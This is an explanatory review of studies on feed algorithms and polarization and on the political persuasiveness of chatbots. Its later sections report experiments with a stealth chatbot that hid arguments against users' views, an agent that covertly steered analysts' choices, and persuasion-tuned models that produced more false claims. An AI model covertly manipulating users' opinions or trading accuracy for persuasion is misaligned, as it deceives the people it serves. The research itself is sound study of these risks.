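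Pushing hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91.2%, and warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 points relative to the control group. Adding hostile posts increased exposure by 23.1%, and warmth fell by 2.48 points. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the national trend in affective polarization. However, nobody knows whether the experimental effect lasted even a week, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades. The study also measured only feelings about the other party, so we can't tell whether people's feelings about their own party changed too.

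Short questions placed in the feed gave similar results for warmth and also picked up changes in mood. People shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. These emotional effects were no longer clear in the survey after the experiment. Neither experiment significantly changed how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

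Both main estimates only just reached statistical significance. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the reduction experiment and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the increase experiment. Before recruiting, the team used a 70-person pilot to choose a sample size intended to detect effects of 2 to 2.5 points 95% of the time. The published intervals imply that the actual chance was much lower. With a standard error of about 1 point, as in the reduction experiment, a true effect of 2 points would be significant only about half the time.

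The two experiments are more convincing together than separately. Warmth rose in one and fell in the other, as the researchers expected. The combined gap of 4.59 points is about three times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 300.

The participants were a favorable group for finding an effect. They used X on a computer, and the team accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. Before the intervention, 32% of the posts participants viewed were about political and social issues, and 10.6% were hostile. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello called the method astute but noted that people willing to install such an extension may not resemble the general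 population. He also said it is unclear whether warmer feelings affect how anyone votes.

### Longer experiments and other platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Their experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for about six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition for ways of ranking posts that might benefit society, took three of the entries and added two methods of their own:

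- moving up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value
- adding news from credible and politically varied outlets

Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people were being friends with supporters of the other party. The gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, as participants rated the other party more warmly and their own less warmly. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1-point change on X, although the X figure covers only feelings about the other party.

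Two of the methods each reduced polarization significantly. Adding news lowered the index by 0.044 SD, and moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down lowered it by 0.042 SD. The other three also had estimated reductions. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five groups shared one control group, as the Meta groups apparently did. Most of the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered did not change, including empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and, surprisingly, news knowledge. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

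Even so, six months is much longer than ten days, so the effect on X is less likely to have been just a brief reaction. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. The extension also could not change what people saw on their phones, so participants had less exposure to each altered feed.

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers there did not need an extension. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement, another limited the influence of extreme users, and the third was chronological. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, people with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much partisans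 dislike each other. A feed can therefore distort how people see others' politics, which is a different outcome from changing their own views.

Experiments on video recommendations have found little effect. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers built a site that imitated YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term. People watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania. This is strong evidence that one evening of slanted recommendations does not make people extreme, but little evidence about the effects of months of them. Participants also had no reason to build up a list of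 followed channels, so the experiments could not test the mechanism proposed for X.

### Why Meta's results looked different

Prior exposure best explains why moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed showed no effect. The X experiment also found no effect when it moved users to a chronological feed, even though switching the algorithm on during the same weeks changed answers to the same questions. Reason reports that Joshua Tucker, one of the Meta project's academic leaders, made a related point when its results came out. He said the finding could not show what the world would have been like without the previous 10 to 15 years of social media.

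But persistent follows can't explain all of Meta's null results. The like-minded-source experiment reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that participants had already chosen to follow, and participants' attitudes still did not change. If follows kept people's views in place, cutting those posts by about a third should have had some effect. Perhaps people's opinions had already settled, or the posts that mattered were too small a part of what Facebook removed. Both explanations are compatible with prior exposure without depending on whom people follow.

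X is also a much more political platform. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues captured were political, compared with 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020. The two figures come from different classifiers and different kinds of users, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much. When a feed has more political posts, a change in ranking can alter more of the political content users see. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because switching the algorithm off on X had no effect either.

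Results from one platform may not even apply to the same platform later. In Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Tucker caution that what was true of Twitter four years ago "might not be relevant to X today." The feed has changed since both experiments. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that AI now fills most of the "For you" tab, using data that outsiders can't identify.

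The experiments also measured different outcomes, which accounts for another part of the contrast. Neither the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off nor the Meta experiments found a change in affective polarization. The algorithm experiment did find effects on policy priorities and views of current events. The Meta experiments concentrated on polarization, knowledge and participation, so they might have missed a shift in which problems people considered urgent. The difference in outcomes can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings about the other party, since the Meta experiments measured affective polarization too.

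The more likely reason for that result is that the team targeted hostile posts. Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's collection that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. Some of the Meta evidence counts against his claim, since Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half without reducing affective polarization. But a post can attack the other party politely, and uncivil posts may have been too rare on Facebook for halving them to matter.

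The Prosocial Ranking Challenge only partly supports the targeting explanation. Moving bridging posts up had no significant effect unless the researchers also moved toxic posts down, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Adding news worked about as well, though it did not target hostile posts.

Chance probably explains some of the contrast between the X and Meta results, but not all of it. The X experiments were much smaller than Meta's, and their estimates are likely to be somewhat too large. Still, the difference between the effects of switching X's algorithm on and switching it off is nearly three standard errors from what equal and opposite effects would produce. The X and Meta effects are also closer in size than the headlines suggest. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD. Meta's like-minded-source experiment could have missed an effect that small among Facebook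 users as a whole, though probably not among its own participants.

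## How persuasive are chatbots that are told to persuade?

Most of what researchers know about chatbots and political opinion comes from survey experiments on overt persuasion. In the largest set of these experiments, a conversation lasting about nine minutes moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Follow-ups suggest that most of a shift like this fades within months. Participants also discussed politics with a chatbot only because researchers had arranged it, so the figure does not directly apply to everyday use.

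### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant first read a statement of political opinion and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They told the chatbot which position to argue for and which of eight approaches to use, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. After two to ten rounds of messages, participants rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

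Participants could stop after two rounds for the same pay, but the average conversation lasted seven. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points toward it on average, no doubt partly because they started further from it.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a gain of about 3 to 3.6 points. In an earlier pair of US studies, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies with contrary results were smaller. Their own study had tens of thousands of participants, so its estimate is probably the better guide.

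### Persuading voters during elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants named the issue (or, for some Americans, the personal trait) that mattered most to their vote and explained why. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two candidates.

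The shift was 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures are gaps between people whose chatbots argued for opposing sides, whereas the UK figure of 9.4 is the gap between people who talked to a chatbot and a control group. If the two chatbots in Canada were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points, roughly half the UK effect.

In the US, talking to a chatbot arguing for the other candidate moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of both the election and the UK research, said this effect was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements, though not huge.

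The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Most Americans had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which would help explain why views shifted more than in the presidential race.

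### Chatbots against advertisements and expert persuaders

A chatbot matters more to an election if it persuades better than the methods campaigns already use. In experiments from late 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

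Newer models have shifted views more than the ads did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because the ad failed to display, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples.

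These results look about twice as large as the UK average, but the two measures differ. Chen and colleagues counted how many people moved into the "agree" categories of a five-point scale. Someone who goes from neutral to mild agreement counts in full on that measure but might move only 10 or 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Human experts are a harder test for chatbots than ads are, because experts can respond to what a person says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered top performers prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and each spent about eight paid hours preparing. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a chatbot. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point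 scale, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | about 13 |

Debaters practiced against the chatbot that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results. No individual persuader among the laypeople or debaters had a higher estimated effect than the chatbots' average.

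The contest suited chatbots in some ways. Everyone typed to strangers, whereas canvassers usually speak to people in person. The software also blocked copying and pasting, so debaters could not use prepared paragraphs. The result is strong evidence about typed conversation, but it doesn't show how a chatbot would compare with a persuasive friend or a good speaker in the room.

### From opinions to actions

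People may report a new opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

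Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the chatbot's effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on signatures. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The two effects may be more closely related than they appear, because the strategies differed little in their effect on signing (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes a correlation hard to detect.

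The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did. A chatbot could therefore affect political participation without changing many minds, and a study that measured only attitudes would miss that effect.

In the contest with human experts, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Signing a petition takes little effort and the bonus was small, so neither result shows that a chatbot can change how someone votes.

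### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Somewhat more of the effect lasted in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their chatbots initially moved views on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points (57%) remained five weeks later. The effect of the three-minute video lasted equally well.

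The evidence from the US election is less certain. Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third of the shift in candidate preference remained over a month later. They based this on how much of each participant's immediate change remained at the follow-up. This method has more statistical power than directly comparing the randomly assigned groups, but it can't fully separate the chatbot's effect from other causes of change. In the direct comparison, 26% of the original effect remained, and the result was not statistically significant.

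The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither chatbots nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

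An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants giving the answer they thought researchers wanted. But if a chatbot shifted someone's opinion by 13 points in spring, only about 2 points of that shift might remain by an autumn election, unless further conversations renewed the effect.

### Why more claims seem to persuade more people

The leading explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is information density, the number of factual claims they fit into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the chatbots' instructions. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to appeal to the participant's moral values moved opinions less than either group. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim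 was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Chatbots were less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. This fits the explanation, but Chen, Kalla and Le point out that telling a chatbot to avoid facts may also make its arguments worse in other ways.

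In the contest with human experts, chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited some chatbots to roughly the debaters' speed and length, those chatbots made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters.

Even so, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The published figures imply that coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as the restricted chatbots that made 12. None of these experiments varied the number of claims alone.

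The newer models also responded less consistently to the information instructions. Chen and colleagues later reused these instructions and found no overall benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive with them, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and statistics were not more persuasive. Information density is still the best-supported explanation for changes in opinion, but telling a chatbot to supply more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

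The training a model receives after its initial training also affects how persuasive it is. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. By comparison, the 2025 experiments suggest that using ten times as much computing power in initial training adds about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose each reply raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, similar to the effect of a much larger commercial model.

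### Personalization adds little

Studies have found little benefit from tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each individual, although many people worry about chatbots using personal data this way. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and gave others details such as age, gender and party as well. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot was not significantly less persuasive when it did not personalize its arguments, though that estimate is imprecise. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages.

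A chatbot without a personal profile can still respond to what someone writes during the conversation, so these experiments test the value of knowing about a person beforehand. Months of someone's private conversations might reveal more than a short questionnaire, but the experiments do not test what a chatbot could do with them.

### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots in the 2025 UK experiments were mostly accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of their claims as more accurate than not. But the instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model,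 training and instructions, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their falsehoods. A chatbot explicitly told to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand's explanation in Scientific American is that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of accurate claims and starts making things up. He also said that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

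Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### An assigned conversation and an available chatbot

All these experiments estimate the effect of an assigned conversation on an assigned topic. The effect of having a chatbot available is a different quantity, averaged over everyone who could use it, including those who never mention politics.

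An attempt to find willing participants outside a survey shows how far apart the two can be. Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, the researchers got 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. In the team's first survey experiment, a conversation had raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. If it had the same effect on these 73 people, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be

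13 × 73 / 8,253 ≈ 0.1 percentage points.

The conversation is equally persuasive in both cases, but more than 99% of the people in the second average never had one.

This problem also affects estimates of what chatbot persuasion costs. Chen and colleagues estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. They assumed that a chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it, but that an ad would have only 1% of its survey effect. The median guess for ads among the 12 experts they consulted was 14%. Using that figure lowers the cost of ads to about $7 per voter, so the apparent advantage of chatbots depends on the 1% assumption.

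Besides low uptake, another difference with deployed chatbots is that their users choose the topic. People who ask about immigration may have firmer or weaker views on it than the average survey participant, so multiplying a survey effect by the share of users who discuss politics could give an estimate that is too high or too low. The chatbots in these experiments were also told to take a side. In the comparison of seven newer models, the models did so in nearly every conversation. This shows that they will argue for a position on request, but not how one-sided their answers are when nobody has asked them to persuade.

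People's beliefs about the chatbot may also matter. Lin and colleagues told their US participants that the AI was neutral. A chatbot with a reputation for bias would probably do worse, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they see the chatbot as politically biased. A warning before the conversation also helps people resist, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to make little difference. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots that introduced themselves as AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human.

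Everyday use could also have larger effects than a single conversation. People return to the same chatbot for months and may come to trust it, and repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. These survey experiments can't show whether that happens because, unlike the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, they don't follow people through weeks of ordinary use.

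## What happens to political views when people use a chatbot in daily life?

In everyday use, a chatbot discusses a policy mainly when the user brings it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden persuasion under this condition, and after eight weeks it had moved participants' views by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points. Most of the gap probably arises because people rarely raise any particular policy, although hidden arguments may also be weaker than open ones. In trials of chatbots as a source of political information, people learned more about the issues, but there is no clear evidence yet that they voted differently.

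### The eight-week experiment

The researchers built a chatbot for the study and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used the stealth version, which argued against their view on an economic policy when the topic came up. The control group used an unmodified version. The third group did too, and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

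The third group makes the result much easier to interpret because it shows how far overt persuasion moved views on the same policy in the same study. Its 21-point shift is similar to the shifts newer models produced in the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

The stealth effect, 0.034 SD, is hard to tell apart from zero in an experiment of this size. If the researchers divided participants equally and nobody dropped out, each group had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was

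√(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.044 SD.

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it, and dropouts would widen it. On these assumptions, the experiment can't establish that the hidden arguments had an effect. It does show that any effect they had was much smaller than the 0.36 SD from an open conversation, since the gap is about seven standard errors.

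Timing probably favored the overt conversation, which came after the period of ordinary use. Its effect had little time to fade, while the effect of a hidden argument from the second week had more than a month. In earlier survey experiments, roughly 40% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the overt effect would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect.

### Weak arguments, or few of them?

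The stealth figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so people who never mentioned the policy dilute it. If the chatbot left those people's views unchanged, the same 0.034 SD could come from very different situations:

| Share of participants who raised the policy | Implied effect on them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

Hidden arguments have little effect in the top row, where everyone hears them. In the bottom row, they are about as persuasive as an open conversation, but few people hear them. If the bottom row is closer to the truth, the average effect would grow as more people discussed the policy with a chatbot.

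Research on conspiracy theories suggests that hiding the intent to persuade makes little difference by itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants' belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points after they talked to a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but had not been instructed to persuade. It fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Neither result differed detectably from the result for the standard persuasive chatbot. The effect was clearly weaker only when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

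Political questions may work differently from conspiracy theories. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but none when it discussed the issue in its usual way. The confidence interval for these ordinary conversations excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had registered as worth finding. A likely reason is that accurate facts about a conspiracy theory nearly all point one way, while facts about a tax or a wage law can support either side. The stealth chatbot's instructions were between these two conditions. It had to argue without being obvious about it, which may have weakened its arguments.

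Covert influence can be strong when it concerns the task a person is working on. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, without the participants' knowledge. They chose the favored option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. Choosing a statistical method also differs from forming a political opinion, since few people have loyalties that would make them resist a suggested method.

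### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

Records of real conversations suggest that few participants in the eight-week experiment would have raised the chosen policy often. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Only 3.9% of the conversations had any political content, even under a broad definition that included asking how a government benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency.

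The share of conversations that touched on politics varied with how the conversations became public. It was 3.3% in WildChat, a collection from people who used ChatGPT through a free service and agreed to the release of their conversations. It was 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share through public links, presumably because people share what they expect to interest others. Within WildChat, the share was 2.3% in North America and 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. It was also higher in long conversations, at 12.4% for those with at least 11 user messages compared with 2.6% for those with just one.

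Across the three collections Zu studied, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, users stated a political position in 8.2% of political conversations, or about one in 370 of all conversations. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8% of the political conversations.

A participant in the experiment who had five chatbot conversations a day would have 280 in eight weeks. At the North American rate, about six would be political, and if the topics matched those in WildChat as a whole, about one would concern policy or legislation of any kind. A single economic policy would come up even less often, so many participants may never have raised it.

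The estimate could be too low. People who know that others may read their conversations might avoid politics, and the study's chatbot may have argued its hidden case in reply to questions about prices or jobs. But the true rate would have to be many times higher for most participants to have encountered that case repeatedly. Low exposure is therefore more likely to be the main reason for the small effect, even if the arguments were also somewhat weaker.

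Surveys give much higher figures than logs because they count people instead of conversations. Someone with two political conversations out of 200 counts as a political user in a survey, but in a log only 1% of their conversations are political. The main surveys also differ from each other. The AI Security Institute questioned 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked about news in August 2025 for *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, and again in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) was about the upcoming US midterms.

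| Survey | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2024 | UK voters who sought information relevant to their vote | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who often or sometimes get news from chatbots | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who do so at least rarely | 25% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults who use chatbots to get news | 13% |
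| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults who use chatbots to search for information | about 40% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026 | US voters expected to seek information from chatbots for the midterms | 15% |

Question wording explains much of the variation. The August 2025 figure is 9%, or 25% if it includes people who "rarely" get news from chatbots. The February 2026 question did not ask about frequency in the same way, so the rise from 9% to 13% may not be real growth. "News" also covers sport and celebrities, and someone who asks a chatbot to explain a candidate's tax plan may not count that as getting news. The midterm figure comes from people predicting their own behavior before the vote, and such predictions are sometimes wrong.

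The percentage also depends on whether the base is all voters or only chatbot users. The UK figure of 13% of voters is the same finding as 32% of chatbot users, because most voters did not use chatbots in 2024. In the US, 51% of adults still did not use them in February 2026, while 24% used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

An average also does not show whether use is concentrated in certain groups. The voters expected to consult chatbots for the midterms were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes some of these groups as among the most persuadable in recent elections. They were also more likely than others to trust AI, though most voters did not. Even if the average effect across all users is small, it could therefore be considerably larger among the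 people whose votes are least settled.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a change of emphasis for Kalla, one of those colleagues, who in March 2026 had joined Chen and colleagues in calling the growing persuasiveness of chatbots a potential threat to democratic societies. One danger they described was that malicious actors could gain control of an AI system people depend on for political information and use it for mass persuasion. The stealth experiment comes close to simulating this, because someone else controls the chatbot without its users knowing. The result is reassuring, but only for one policy over eight weeks.

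Evidence from political campaigns supports the same conclusion, though it is much less rigorous. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about one targeted voter in 400. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

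Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This shows very little, since polls can miss for many reasons and most of the spending went on advertisements rather than conversations. The comparison is also limited because campaigns have to interrupt people, while users of a deployed chatbot come to it by choice. The obstacle for the chatbot is that users may talk about other things, which no longer applies once they ask about politics.

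The stealth experiment also covered just one policy. Anyone who wanted to shift public opinion through a popular chatbot would probably slant its answers on many subjects, which would affect far more conversations. Each opinion might still move only slightly, but small shifts on many issues could together change which party someone prefers. Such a chatbot could also raise subjects unprompted, which the experiment didn't test, though users might notice.

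One limitation is that participants used a chatbot built for the study, and it is hard to judge whether this led the study to overestimate or underestimate the effect. Participants may have kept using their usual chatbot for some questions, which would have reduced their exposure to the hidden arguments. They may also have trusted an unfamiliar chatbot less than one they had used for a year. But taking part in a study could have led them to use the study's chatbot more than they otherwise would.

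Eight weeks may be too short for small influences to build up, but older ones also fade in the meantime. Suppose that each month of use adds the same amount and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each following month. An effect of 0.034 SD after two months then implies that each month adds about 0.024 SD, and the total levels off at

0.024 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.04 SD.

On this assumption, even years of use would add little. But the assumption may be too favorable. In the contest between chatbots and expert persuaders, about 15% of the chatbots' effect remained after five to ten months, more than steady fading at this rate would leave. If a small part of each month's effect never faded, the total would keep growing.

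People may also start to raise politics more often. The 2024 US election provides a partial test, because Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump. US users did not bring up politics substantially more often after the call. But when they did, they were more likely to state an opinion, and their messages were more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Conversations outside the US did not change comparably. Big events may therefore affect how people talk to chatbots about politics more than how often they do. The comparison provides little evidence on whether people will gradually raise politics more often as chatbots replace search engines. If three times as many people raised the policy and reacted in the same way, the average stealth effect would be about 0.1 SD.

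How much a 1-point shift matters depends on whose views move and in which direction. If only the 24% of US adults who use chatbots daily shifted, the change would be about a quarter of a percentage point across all adults, which could matter in a very close election. But the stealth chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so shifts by people on opposite sides would partly cancel out. A chatbot with a political goal would push everyone the same way, and might have little effect on those who already agreed.

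The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for the average user but less well for people who do hear the argument. This group is fairly small at any moment, but it includes people who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure the week before they vote.

### Looking up political information

Most political messages to chatbots ask for information, so trials in which people use chatbots to get information are closer to ordinary behavior than experiments with persuasive chatbots. But these trials mainly measure what people know, and people can become better informed without changing their views.

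The AI Security Institute recruited 2,858 people in the UK and asked how much they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards, they believed true claims more and false claims less, especially on the topics they had researched. The improvement was almost the same for chatbots and search, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

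That last result seems to conflict with the finding that pushing chatbots to persuade makes them less accurate, but the two studies measured different things. One checked the claims chatbots made. The other, the UK test, measured people's beliefs about claims the researchers had picked, so it would miss an invented statistic that had no bearing on those claims. It also wouldn't detect a chatbot that stated only true facts but chose the ones that favored one side. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its trials used short sessions with a few models in one country.

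In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot on decisions voters were about to make. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for certain drug and theft crimes. Half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, and the other half had a digital copy of the guide. Everyone then took a quiz with their source still open.

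The chatbot raised the share of correct answers from 75.7% to 89.4% on questions whose answers were deep in the guide. It made no difference on questions answered in the first page or two. People with the chatbot were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to the harder questions. They spent 80% longer looking into questions of their own, and 11.6% clicked through to information about another measure, compared with 6.8% of the guide group.

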